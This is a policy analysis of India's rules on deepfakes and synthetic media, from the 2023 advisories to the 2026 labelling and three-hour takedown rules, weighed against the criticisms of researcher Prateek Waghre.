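# Prateek Waghre on India's Rules for Deepfakes and Synthetic Media

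## Waghre's background and the deepfake advisories of 2023 and 2024

Prateek Waghre is an Indian technology policy researcher and a critic of the Indian government's response to deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) first sent online platforms advisories, which were letters explaining what it expected of them. Binding rules followed in February 2026. They require platforms to label "synthetically generated information", the legal term for AI-made or AI-altered content, and to take down unlawful material much faster than before. The Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, has also sent political parties advisories on labelling.

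Waghre worked in technology before moving into policy. He was a researcher at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank, and then joined the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, where he was policy director and executive director. By January 2026, when he published *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, he was a fellow at Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy. His record on deepfakes is short, and the fullest early statement is an interview in the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, from the spring of 2024. The foundation also wrote to the government in its own name during these years, but its letters are not evidence of Waghre's personal views.

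### Safe harbour and Rule 3(1)(b)

Nearly everything MeitY has done about deepfakes depends on a legal protection called safe harbour. Under Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000, an intermediary (a service that stores or transmits other people's content, such as a social network, a messaging app or a web host) is not liable for what its users post. To keep this protection, the intermediary must carry out the "due diligence" duties in the IT Rules of 2021, which MeitY writes and can amend. The Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023* explains that, under Rule 7, an intermediary that does not comply with the rules can lose its safe harbour.

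At that point the company loses a defence. If someone posts a forged video that damages a person's reputation, safe harbour means the police or the victim must pursue whoever made or posted it. Without safe harbour, the platform can face prosecution too, for instance under Section 469 of the Indian Penal Code, which punished forgery meant to harm a reputation. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, gave that example in MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), a written reply to parliament.

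The arrangement gives a cautious company reason to remove posts. A large platform loses very little by taking down a lawful post, but it may lose the defence if it leaves up an unlawful one. Justice Gautam Patel of the Bombay High Court made this point in January 2024, in a case about a different part of the rules. According to the Supreme Court Observer, he called intermediaries a "vulnerable segment" because they would comply with takedown requests to avoid the risk.

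Rule 3(1)(b) is the most important due diligence duty for deepfakes. It lists eleven kinds of content that users may not post. Two of them apply to deepfakes: misinformation and patently false information, in clause (v), and content that impersonates another person, in clause (vi). Platforms must tell users about the list. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to stop users from posting what is on it, according to the ministry's summary in Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023). Deepfakes had no entry of their own, and the ministry held that they did not need one because a deepfake was simply misinformation made with AI.

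Other rules fix how quickly a platform must act once it hears about a piece of content. In early 2024, going by Chandrasekhar's reply, the limits were these:

| What starts the clock | Rule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a government notice | 3(1)(d) | 36 hours |
| A complaint about any content on the Rule 3(1)(b) list | 3(2) | 72 hours |
| A complaint from the person shown (or their representative) about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed image | 3(2) | 24 hours |

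### The Mandanna video and the advisories of late 2023

On 9 October 2023 Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer, posted a video of herself on Instagram. Someone then replaced her face with that of Rashmika Mandanna, a well-known film actor. Alt News noted in its fact-check, *AI deepfake video of actress Rashmika Mandanna goes viral*, that Patel's own face shows for a split second as she enters a lift in the first frames, before Mandanna's covers it. In *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row*, The Quint traced the fake to an Instagram fan page that had shared it on 18 October. Within days the fake had more than 8.2 million views, and the page later posted more deepfakes of Mandanna. Delhi Police eventually arrested the deepfake's creator, according to the OECD's *Rashmika Mandanna speaks out against viral deepfake video* (2024).

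By early November the actor Amitabh Bachchan was saying that Mandanna had a strong case for legal action, and the government had to respond. Chandrasekhar did so on X on 6 November, telling platforms that the IT Rules already obliged them to "ensure no misinformation is posted by any user". PetaPixel's *India is Rocked by Deepfake Video Scandal Featuring Bollywood Star* (2023) reproduces the post. Rule 3(1)(b) requires only reasonable efforts, and no service that lets the public upload video could prevent all misinformation.

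MeitY issued its advisory the next day to significant social media intermediaries, meaning platforms with more than five million registered users in India. It asked them to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, to act on them within the time limits in the rules, and to remove reported content promptly. It also reminded them that they could lose their protection under Section 79 if they failed to do so.

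News reports differ on how quickly platforms had to remove deepfakes. The ministry's statement, which Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation* set out point by point, gave platforms 36 hours from a report. Inc42's *Rashmika Mandanna's Fake Video* has the same figure, but Film Information's *Govt. Orders Removal of Deepfakes Within 24 Hours of Complaint* (2023) has 24. The trade magazine Campaign published both figures. Campaign India's *Government issues advisory to social media platforms after Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake video* (2023) reported 36 hours on 7 November, and Campaign Asia (2023) reported 24 a day later under the same headline.

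Both time limits come from the rules. Under Rule 3(1)(d), a platform has 36 hours to act when a court or the government tells it to. Under Rule 3(2), it has 24 hours when the person in an intimate or impersonating image complains. Inc42 notes that MeitY had itself used the 24-hour limit in an earlier advisory on deepfakes, in February 2023. So a woman in Mandanna's position who complained to Instagram had a claim to removal within a day, whatever the November statement implied about reports in general. Chandrasekhar's reply to parliament three months later did not clear up the confusion, although the exercise was meant to remind companies of duties they already had. He listed a complaint by an impersonated person under the 36-hour rule, and then listed impersonation again under the 24-hour rule.

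Prime Minister Narendra Modi also warned about deepfakes on 17 November. He reportedly asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to flag them after seeing what he took to be a synthetic video of himself performing the garba, a traditional dance. Waghre later pointed out that the video was not synthetic. The dancer was a man known as the prime minister's double. A perfect deepfake detector would therefore not have flagged the video, and a labelling rule for AI content would not have applied to it. Waghre himself focuses on Modi's consistency, since in May 2024 the prime minister praised a dance video of himself that was synthetic.

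The two IT ministers then gave different accounts of whether the law needed to change. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior of the two, met the platforms on 23 November and promised new regulation, which might be an amendment, new rules or a new law. "We will start drafting regulation today itself," he told reporters, according to Udayavani's *New regulation to tackle deepfakes soon; Vaishnaw meets social media platforms* (2023). After a meeting with the same industry, Chandrasekhar announced that the companies all agreed the existing Act and rules were adequate for dealing with deepfakes, ThePrint reported. He gave them seven days to bring their terms of use into line. The companies may have agreed under pressure, since two people at the meeting told Dawn (2023) that he had called reminders to users "non-negotiable" and had said he would issue directions if the companies did not comply.

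Chandrasekhar's approach prevailed for the time being. On 26 December MeitY sent a second advisory, this time to all intermediaries, directing them to align their terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b). Platforms were to explain what content was prohibited when a user first registered and again at every login and upload, a passage that The Week quotes in full. They were to warn users about criminal penalties, identify and remove misinformation and impersonation (deepfakes included), and let victims report violations through the app. They also had to obey the Grievance Appellate Committees, government-appointed bodies that hear appeals when a platform rejects a complaint. Another item concerned advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. Vaishnaw's draft had not appeared by then, and the ministry declined to share the advisory's full text, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory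 to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023).

Waghre does not seem to have commented publicly on any of this at the time; at least, no statement by him on deepfakes from the last months of 2023 is easy to find. The Internet Freedom Foundation did respond, in a letter to the ministry that was circulating by mid-January 2024. Digital Watch's *Internet Freedom Foundation raises concerns over Indian IT Ministry’s deepfake advisory* summarises the letter, in which the foundation feared arbitrary censorship, found the plans for further regulation unclear, asked for wide public consultation and warned against leaving content monitoring to automated tools. Waghre's later interview discusses some of the same issues, but these were the organisation's positions, and attributing them to him would be a guess.

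### The advisory on "unreliable" AI models

A chatbot's answer about Prime Minister Modi prompted MeitY's third advisory in the series. In February 2024, a post on X showed that Google's AI model Gemini, when asked whether Modi was a fascist, had answered that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Chandrasekhar said the answer directly violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and several provisions of criminal law, but he did not explain how it broke the rule.

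On 1 March the ministry told platforms to obtain its "explicit permission" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. It also told them to ensure that their systems showed no bias and did not threaten the electoral process, and to mark synthetic media with identifiers or metadata so that people could recognise it. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* describes a pop-up that would warn users that the model could be wrong. The deepfake provisions were now part of a much larger licensing requirement for AI products.

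Start-up founders objected at once. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied that only "significant platforms" had to comply. He then said in a second post that a company could protect itself from liability by seeking permission, in case an untested system did harm.

Amber Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, criticised that defence within the week. An advisory has no statutory force and can only clarify what the law already requires. If this one only restated existing duties, it was hard to see which law allowed the ministry to offer extra protection to companies that asked for permission first. If permission did work as insurance, it would be as useful to start-ups as to Google, yet the minister had just excluded them. Neither the Act nor the rules defined "platform", "unreliable" or "undertested", so a developer could not know whether its model needed permission.

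The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March and dropped the permission requirement, as IPRMENTLAW records. Almost two years later, in the January 2026 essay, Waghre called the first version "ill-conceived" in passing. The only support he adds is that the minister never specified how Gemini had broken the rules. Sinha had used the same word in March 2024 and argued for it.

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) is more generous, treating the quick withdrawal as evidence of the government's agility. The ministry did listen, and two weeks is fast. But the faults that Sinha listed were obvious from the text, and a short consultation would have revealed them before the ministry told every AI company in the country that it might need a licence. The critics were right about this advisory, and the best evidence is that the ministry itself backed down on the central demand.

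None of the three advisories was law, but companies had reason to take them seriously because MeitY writes the due diligence rules and referred to them in each advisory. Mondaq's *India's IT Ministry issues advisory on AI products* (2024) notes that MeitY issued the March advisory under the same rules that set the conditions for safe harbour. A company could ignore an advisory and later argue in court that it had been free to do so, but few would want to be the test case. In 2026 MeitY proposed making its advisories binding.

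### Waghre's objections in 2024

Waghre's interview with the Reuters Institute appeared a few weeks before India's general election. The article gives his views mostly in the interviewer's words.

When asked whether AI or deepfakes deserved separate treatment, Waghre said that this was secondary. He saw the core problem as the lack of long-term measures against non-consensual imagery of every kind. Victims of revenge porn or morphed pictures had lacked a clear grievance mechanism since well before face-swapping became easy. He made a similar complaint about political falsehoods, saying that nobody had done enough to find out what news Indians consume, or whether and how a steady supply of partisan and false material affects them.

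The Mandanna case fits the first half of this argument well. She was harmed because a stranger put her face on another woman's body for an audience of millions, and an equally convincing picture made by a cruder method would have harmed her in the same way. But AI increases the number of fakes people can make. The fan page that made the first video could make several more within weeks, and a remedy that requires the victim to complain about each one works badly at that volume. This is a reason to take the technology more seriously than "secondary" suggests, although it also strengthens his case for better remedies.

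His other objections concern the wording of the IT Rules, which MeitY had amended in October 2022 and April 2023. Platforms previously had to inform users about prohibited content, but the amended rules required them to make reasonable efforts to restrict users from posting it. Waghre called the new duty vague and broad, and noted that the government had not clarified what counted as reasonable efforts despite being asked during consultation. The minister's own statements support his criticism. Within two days in November 2023, the ministry described the duty as "reasonable efforts" in its advisory, and Chandrasekhar described it on X as a guarantee that no user would post misinformation. A platform that scanned every upload for known fakes but missed one would have met the first standard but not the second.

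Waghre also objected to a phrase in the amended rules about a person who "knowingly and intentionally communicates any misinformation". The rules neither defined misinformation nor set criteria for judging intent. He saw a contradiction in the phrase as well, because "misinformation" generally implies that the person spreading the falsehood does not mean to deceive.

The missing definition is the more serious of these two complaints. Researchers usually reserve "misinformation" for honest error and call deliberate falsehood "disinformation", but many people use the first word for both, and a court could easily read the rule that way. No choice of terms solves the problem of intent. The person who swapped Mandanna's face into the video knew it was false, but many of those who shared it presumably believed it. The platform has to decide within hours and sees only the file, which is identical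 in both cases.

Waghre also opposed a related provision in the April 2023 amendment, which obliged intermediaries to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the central government's business that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". Kunal Kamra, a comedian, and several media associations challenged it, and on 31 January 2024 the two Bombay High Court judges hearing the case disagreed. Justice Patel held that the words had no objective limits and that the amendment let the government rule on the truth of claims about itself. Justice Neela Gokhale found the challenge premature because it rested on fears of abuse that had not happened, and she thought the amendment did not cover satire or opinion anyway. The government set up the unit on 20 March 2024, and the Supreme Court suspended it the following day. In September a third judge, A.S.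 Chandurkar, broke the tie by agreeing with Patel that the provision was unconstitutional.

The government appealed, and on 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment in the meantime (Supreme Court Observer, *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*). The Chief Justice spoke of the need for clearly defined safeguards but, according to Bawa (2026) in *'Important Issue'*, also complained about how social media platforms behave, so the outcome is open. The High Court's ruling supports Waghre's view that undefined words in such rules are dangerous, but it does not settle his objection to Rule 3(1)(b) as a whole, because the judges struck down only the fact-check provision and left the general prohibition on misinformation in place.

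The ministers consistently responded that existing law already dealt with deepfakes. This was a better answer than Waghre's remark about grievance mechanisms suggests. The victim of a morphed image could demand its removal within 24 hours and, if the platform refused, go to a Grievance Appellate Committee. Victims could also report cybercrime through a national portal and a telephone helpline. MeitY listed all of these remedies for parliament in February 2024, but gave no figures for how many people had used them or how often platforms had met the deadline, so it is unclear whether they worked for people less famous than Mandanna. Even in her case, the video spread for more than two weeks before the ministry wrote to anyone, although the 24-hour rule was already in force.

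The government did not keep to its answer for long either. MeitY told the Delhi High Court that it had set up a deepfake committee in November 2024. In October 2025, nearly two years after Vaishnaw promised that drafting would start the same day, the ministry published a draft amendment on synthetic media.

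## The duty to label synthetic media, from the 2025 draft to the 2026 rules

MeitY published its draft on 22 October 2025 and took comments until 6 November. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, the ministry's explanatory note cited the growing misuse of deepfakes and other synthetic media as the reason for the new duties. The final rules appeared in the official gazette on 10 February 2026 and took effect ten days later. They narrowed the draft's definition of synthetically generated information (SGI), dropped its best-known requirement, a label covering a tenth of the picture, and added new duties.

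### What counts as synthetic

MeitY's draft *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defined SGI as any information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". The definition did not mention AI, real people or deception, and "information" covered text as well as pictures and sound. Read literally, it included a spell-checked letter, because software had modified the letter and it looked authentic.

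The final version, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), keeps the first phrase but adds conditions. The material must be audio, visual or audio-visual, which excludes text, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026). It must also portray a person or event in a way that is, or would probably be seen as, "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". An AI-made cartoon of a minister is no longer SGI, because nobody would mistake it for the real minister.

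The final rules also have three exemptions. Routine or good-faith editing is exempt if it does not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent" the substance, context or meaning of the original. The ordinary preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research material is also exempt, unless it produces a false document. The third exemption covers software used solely to improve things like accessibility, clarity or translation, provided it does not generate or alter any material part of the original.

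| Item | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A colour-corrected photo | SGI | Exempt, unless the change misrepresents what the photo shows |
| A dubbed speech | SGI | Depends on whose voice the listener hears |
| A cloned voice | SGI | SGI if it sounds real |

The final text lists "colour adjustment" among the exempt edits, so a photographer can brighten a wedding picture without labelling it. The exemption does not cover tinting an evening sky orange to make a town look as if it is burning.

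The dubbed speech is harder to classify. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a list of frequently asked questions, puts translations outside SGI and voice cloning inside it, but an AI dubbing tool can translate a speech and deliver it in a clone of the speaker's voice. A translation loses its exemption if the tool generates a material part of the audio, and the voice is surely a material part of a speech. The better reading is that a dub in a cloned voice needs a label and a dub by a human interpreter does not. The ministry's answers cannot settle the point, because they come with a notice that they are not a legal document.

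In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, a post on the intellectual property blog SpicyIP, Nanda writes that the final rules "significantly expanded" the definition. The definition is longer, but each added condition narrows what it covers. Nanda himself calls the draft "extraordinarily overbroad" and welcomes the exemptions.

### What platforms must block and what they must label

The draft required a label on all SGI. The final rules require one only on SGI that they do not ban. Services must use technical measures to stop users from making or sharing SGI that breaks any law. The ban expressly includes sexual and child abuse material, false documents, material about obtaining explosives or arms, and false depictions of a real person or event "in a manner that is likely to deceive".

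The label is for realistic synthetic material that does not deceive anyone about what happened, such as a documentary's reconstruction of a real accident or an actor's cloned voice reading a script the actor approved. A convincing fake of a politician confessing to a crime is not supposed to be online at all, even with a label.

Satire could require a label or be prohibited, depending on whether viewers are likely to believe it. A platform must label a realistic AI video of a minister apologising for the potholes in his constituency if viewers will get the joke, but must block it if they are likely to think it is real. The rules do not state whether a clear label would remove the deception and make the video lawful. Nanda objects that the threshold is low, since a realistic picture with some potential to deceive may be enough, whereas courts in celebrity deepfake cases usually ask for evidence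 of harm.

### The 10% rule and provenance metadata

The 2025 draft required a visual label to cover at least ten percent of the "surface area of the visual display". On a vertical phone video of 1080 by 1920 pixels, the smallest label allowed would be a band 192 pixels high across the full width, or a box of 480 by 432 pixels in a corner.

For audio, the draft required the label to be audible "during the initial ten percent of its duration", which is the first six minutes of a 60-minute podcast. The more natural reading is that a brief notice at some point in those six minutes would have been enough, because the draft used "covering" only for pictures. On a strict reading, the notice would have had to last all six minutes. Under either reading, a ten-second voice message would have had only one second for its notice, which is a problem because short messages in a cloned voice are a likely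 tool for fraud.

The final rules drop the draft's 10% figure. A visual label must be prominent, "easily noticeable and adequately perceivable", and audio must begin with a prominent spoken disclosure. Nanda calls this a significant improvement because the 10% figure had no real connection to the rules' aim.

The ministry also tightened the duty by requiring both a label and provenance metadata, which is embedded in the file and records how, and with which tool, it was made. The draft had required a label or permanent metadata, but confusingly required the metadata to be visible or audible too. Under the final rules, the metadata must include a unique identifier for the service that made or altered the file, "to the extent technically feasible". Services may not help users remove the label or the metadata. For example, the ministry's FAQ rules out "remove watermark" and "export without metadata"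 options.

The draft applied this duty to services that help users create or alter SGI. The final text also covers services that help users publish, transmit or share it, which on its face includes messaging apps and web hosts. A messaging service can rarely determine which tool made a video, and with end-to-end encryption it cannot view the video at all. The feasibility exception may excuse the service from adding metadata, but not from adding the visible label. Unless the ministry or a court reads the rule more narrowly, encrypted services have a labelling duty they cannot perform.

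### User declarations and the duty to verify them

The largest platforms, called significant social media intermediaries, have a further duty that hardly changed between the draft and the final rules. Before publishing a user's content, they must ask the user whether it is SGI and check the answer by technical means. If either the answer or the check indicates SGI, they must label it. The FAQ suggests a prompt reading "AI-generated: Yes/No", followed by a check of the file's metadata and other detection signals.

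That prompt does not match the legal definition. A user who posts an AI-made cartoon would truthfully answer yes, though the cartoon is not SGI. If a user edits a real interview by hand so that the speaker seems to confess to something, the truthful answer is no, but the clip may well be SGI because the definition covers anything altered on a computer.

Checking the answers is difficult because most uploads are presumably genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 of every 10,000 uploads are SGI and a detector correctly classifies 95% of both synthetic and genuine files. It would flag 475 of the 500 synthetic files and 475 of the 9,500 genuine ones, so half of the labels would be wrong. A wrong label on a filtered image or a holiday video does little damage, but a wrong label on real footage of police violence would give the police a reason to dismiss it as fake.

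The rules don't make clear how much error platforms are allowed. A platform fails in its due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that breaks the rules, which suggests that honest mistakes are excused. But an explanatory note in the same rule extends the platform's responsibility to taking "reasonable and proportionate technical measures" to check declarations, and to ensuring that no SGI is published without a declaration or label. This could mean that platforms must only take reasonable measures to prevent unlabelled SGI, or that they have an absolute duty to prevent it. Waghre had complained in 2024 of similar uncertainty about the "reasonable efforts" that platforms must make against misinformation.

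### The objections that Waghre collected

Waghre's January 2026 essay came out between the draft and the final rules. One paragraph summarises other people's praise, criticism and suggestions for improving the draft, so the objections in it should not be attributed to him. Critics thought that the definitions were too broad and the fixed percentage was arbitrary. Some doubted that labels would slow the spread of fakes, or that user declarations would be meaningful. Others questioned whether MeitY could use the IT Rules to regulate AI generators, which may not be intermediaries. Some also feared that vague standards would lead platforms to censor pre-emptively. Waghre adds that industry groups shared several of these concerns.

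The ministry deleted the percentage and removed much of the overbreadth by rewriting the definition. In *India’s New IT Rules on Deepfakes Threaten to Entrench Online Censorship*, Gupta (2025), a Delhi advocate, had also complained that the draft put parody and political commentary under the same rules as malicious deepfakes, with no exceptions for satire, news reporting, research or art. The definition he quotes differs from the ministry's text, but his complaint applies equally to the draft's actual wording. The 2026 rules exempt research and teaching material, but not satire, news or art.

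Gupta also called the draft a form of prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. This was an overstatement in November 2025, when the new duties were to declare, check and label. It is a fairer description of the final rules, which require services to prevent deceptive SGI from being shared. He offers the American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 as a better model. That law punishes publishing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-made. It is narrower and clearer, but it would not help a politician whose voice someone has cloned.

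The objection about AI generators remains unanswered. An intermediary handles other people's content, whereas an image generator creates the content itself. If the generator is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour, so the penalty for failing to label, which is the loss of safe harbour, does not affect it. Nanda also argues that AI systems are too unpredictable to be "computer resources" under the IT Act. This is less persuasive, because the Act's definition includes software and does not require predictability.

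On 29 July 2026 the government told parliament that an AI service's status "depends upon the nature of the service provided", as ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported. So five months after the rules took effect, a company with an image generator still could not learn from the ministry whether it had to label anything. This uncertainty matters less than it did under the draft because the duty now also covers the services where people share fakes, which are clearly intermediaries, but those services depend on the generator for the metadata.

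The final rules protect a platform that removes content to comply, even if an automated tool made the decision, and do not penalise it for removing lawful content by mistake. Nanda expects the stricter duties to make platforms over-screen, and he notes that automated tools handle satire and India's many languages badly. This worry about anticipatory compliance is somewhat smaller for labels, since a wrongly labelled video stays online. It is more serious for the duty to block, where the platform must guess whether viewers will be deceived.

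### Waghre's own comments on the final rules

After the final rules appeared, Waghre, by then head of programmes at the Tech Global Institute, said in Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* that a blanket percentage may have been impractical, particularly for audio. But he also thought that vagueness would cause problems, because each platform would interpret "prominent" differently.

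Both comments are fair, and together they leave the ministry few options. But it could have avoided both an arbitrary number and an undefined adjective by requiring, for instance, a spoken notice in the first few seconds of a recording and, on video, text of a minimum height relative to the frame. Either requirement would work for a ten-second clip as well as for a one-hour programme, and platforms would know what to build.

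Waghre also said that tools for removing the watermarks on AI-generated videos had appeared almost immediately, and that "people will find ways to remove them or crop them". The draft's large label would not have prevented this. If the 192-pixel band ran along the bottom of the video, a user could crop the frame to 1080 by 1728 pixels and remove the whole label while losing only a tenth of the picture.

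The government can argue for labelling even if labels can be removed. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of parliament in August 2026 that clear labels and traceable metadata let users easily identify synthetic material and help to prevent deception, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). This is reasonable for people with no wish to deceive. An advertiser or a parody account has little reason to crop out a label, so viewers know what they are watching. If the label is removed, the final rules provide two other safeguards, the metadata and the platform's check at upload.

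Someone who wants to deceive people can get around most of this. They can crop the video, make a screen recording (a new file, which need not carry the old metadata) and answer no when the platform asks whether it is AI-generated. Only the platform's detector could then catch the fake. They could also use a generator that runs on their own computer and adds no marks. Waghre's objection is therefore strongest for the most harmful fakes. The ministry seems to have accepted part of it, since the final rules require platforms to block deceptive SGI and no longer rely on a label to make it safe.

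### The April 2026 proposal for continuous labels

On 21 April 2026, two months after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed changing the labelling duty again. It added the change to a package of draft amendments already open for comment and extended the comment deadline from 29 April to 7 May. The rule then in force required "prominent visibility in the visual display". Deccan Chronicle reports that the ministry wanted to replace those words with a requirement for "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label "throughout the duration of the content". ThePrint explained that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough.

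The reason was "unsatisfactory compliance" with the existing duty, according to *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over ‘unsatisfactory compliance’* (2026), in which the exam-preparation service Vision IAS summarises a newspaper report. The phrase could mean that platforms were ignoring the rule or that they were following it in ways the ministry disliked. If they were showing a label for two seconds and calling it prominent, Waghre's prediction had come true within weeks. Platforms also had only ten days to prepare for the final text, although the declaration and verification duties had been public since October.

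The new wording would settle how long the label must stay on screen, which "prominent" leaves open. People could no longer remove the label by cutting off the first few seconds of the video, which is the easiest way to do it. The wording would not settle how large the label must be or stop anyone from cropping it out. Nothing would change for audio, where a notice at the start would still be enough.

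The continuous label does not appear to have become law. Outlook Money noted that it was part of the same package as the proposal to make MeitY's advisories binding. On 22 August, a government official said the ministry might bring the advisories rule into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

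## Three-hour takedowns and the disclosure of users' identities

The February 2026 rules also shortened the deadlines for removing content and let platforms disclose a user's identity to a person who complains. Neither change was in the draft that MeitY had opened for public comment, though the draft did propose a label size that the ministry later dropped. ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026) reported that the draft kept the old 36-hour limit for official orders. The disclosure clause was also absent from the draft, according to *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) by the human rights group WITNESS.

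### Who can demand a removal

MeitY's FAQ gives the old and new limits. The last column depends on who is asking.

| What starts the clock | Before | Now | What the platform has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court order | 36 hours | 3 hours | Which posts the order covers |
| A written notice from an authorised officer | 36 hours | 3 hours | Whether to obey or contest it |
| A complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours | Whether the content fits that description |
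| Any other request for removal under Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours | Whether the rule prohibits the content |

A platform that refuses still risks losing its safe harbour, and the incentive to remove too much predates the 2026 rules. The text in *Notice IT Rules 2021 dated 1st June 2022* (2022) already let platforms take down prohibited content, voluntarily or after a complaint, without losing that protection.

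*India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) notes that government notices can rest on any Indian law. Since October 2025, only senior officials may send them, and they must give written reasons, according to Scroll's *Centre amends IT Rules to allow only senior officials*. MeitY's FAQ puts the minimum rank at deputy inspector general, a senior police grade. Agencies send the notices through Sahyog, an online portal the government launched in 2024. *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) cites official figures showing that platforms received about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, or nearly 2,000 a day. State authorities sent 82% of them.

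India also has an older blocking power, Section 69A of the IT Act. Sinha explains that the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015 because it covered only narrow grounds, such as sovereignty and public order, and gave affected speakers a chance to be heard. Officers who instead use Rule 3(1)(d) can cite any statute and don't have to hear the speaker.

### Waghre's argument about the deadlines

Waghre told Outlook India that the three-hour rule "applies to everything". He was correct, because the government also changed the deadline for ordinary text posts and genuine videos, although it presented its rules as a response to deepfakes. Kahaan Mehta of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, read the text the same way in ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026).

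Waghre also argued that platforms cannot realistically determine what is unlawful within two or three hours. Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, told ThePrint that removal could be done "instantly", and pointed out that platforms already take down pirated cricket clips within minutes. But copyright systems find copies by comparing uploads with files that the owners have supplied, and that method cannot establish whether an accusation against a minister is defamatory.

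An industry expert also called the deadline "doable", because platforms meet similar ones during elections. The expert said that when the government emails an order, "they click the link and take it down". Waghre never said it was impossible for a platform to obey an order this way, without assessing it. The Broadband India Forum, a trade body whose members include Meta and Google, doubted that two or three hours would be enough for the companies' internal checks and approvals. Both accounts can be true, since a company can meet the deadline by skipping the checks.

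Waghre's premise does not always hold, though, because platforms do not have to determine lawfulness when a court orders a removal. A judge has already decided the question, and the platform only has to find the post. The three-hour deadline is still hard to meet in practice, mostly for small services without staff on duty overnight.

The objection is much stronger for a government notice. Nobody independent has reviewed the officer's view, and the officer may work for the government that the post criticises. The platform is the only party that can object, and it has three hours to get advice on whatever law the officer has cited.

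When a user complains, the platform has even less time and no official decision to rely on, but the complaint is usually easier to judge. A moderator can see whether a picture shows nudity, and a woman who says she is the person in it and never agreed to its publication has a strong claim even if she is mistaken about some detail. Complaints about impersonation are harder to judge because someone's face can be used in a parody as well as in a fraud.

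The government's best reason for speed also concerns intimate images. Singh cited Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which users had prompted to make sexualised pictures of women and minors without consent. After a government notice in January 2026, X blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. If such a picture comes down after 36 hours, Singh said, "the damage is done". WITNESS, otherwise a critic of the rules, agrees that swift action is justified for such images because every view adds to the harm.

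This is a good argument for the two-hour limit but a much weaker one for the three-hour limit on everything else. Singh did not explain why a disputed claim about a politician's finances needs the same urgency. Some in the industry favour a "stop-the-clock" arrangement, in which a platform temporarily restricts a post while it reviews it more fully. That would suit a suspected fake of a private person but would work less well for political speech, because a post that reappears after polling day has lost most of its value.

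### From automation to the removal of lawful posts

Waghre concluded in Outlook India that platforms may rely more on automated systems to meet the deadlines. In ThePrint he went further, saying that short timelines and severe liability give platforms an incentive to comply at once, "even in borderline or contested cases". He thus predicted that platforms will take down lawful posts, although he framed this as an incentive and did not estimate its size.

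Others put it more strongly. The Internet Freedom Foundation, which Waghre had left by then, wrote of "automated over-removal" in a statement reproduced in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026). The foundation and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US research group, warned of "collateral censorship", according to *India's tougher AI social media rules spark censorship fears* in Barron's.

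Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, Sinha reports. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies rather than formal government orders. The February rules amended Rule 4(4) to require large platforms to use automated tools to find and block exact copies of material they have already removed under Rule 3(1)(d). Previously, platforms only had to "endeavour" to use such tools.

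Waghre was therefore right about automation, but he expected the deadlines to cause it, and much of it came from a direct legal duty. Meta's total also doesn't measure how much lawful speech was removed. If one unlawful video had 10,000 exact copies, removing them all would add 10,000 to the total without removing any lawful speech.

Individual cases are better evidence. Between 29 September and 23 November 2026, Meta blocked access in India to a series of posts by the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party. They included birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes featuring the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Meta later reinstated some of the posts, which suggests it had made mistakes. Instagram also restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya and took down two reels in which the legal news site LiveLaw reported on Supreme Court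 proceedings.

It is unclear how a search for exact copies would catch a wedding invitation. The invitation may have reused a photograph of Gandhi covered by an earlier notice, or Meta's system may match more loosely than the company says. Even perfect matching would cause errors, because a clip that is unlawful in one post may be lawful in a news report about that post. None of these examples appears to have been a deepfake, which supports Waghre's point about scope.

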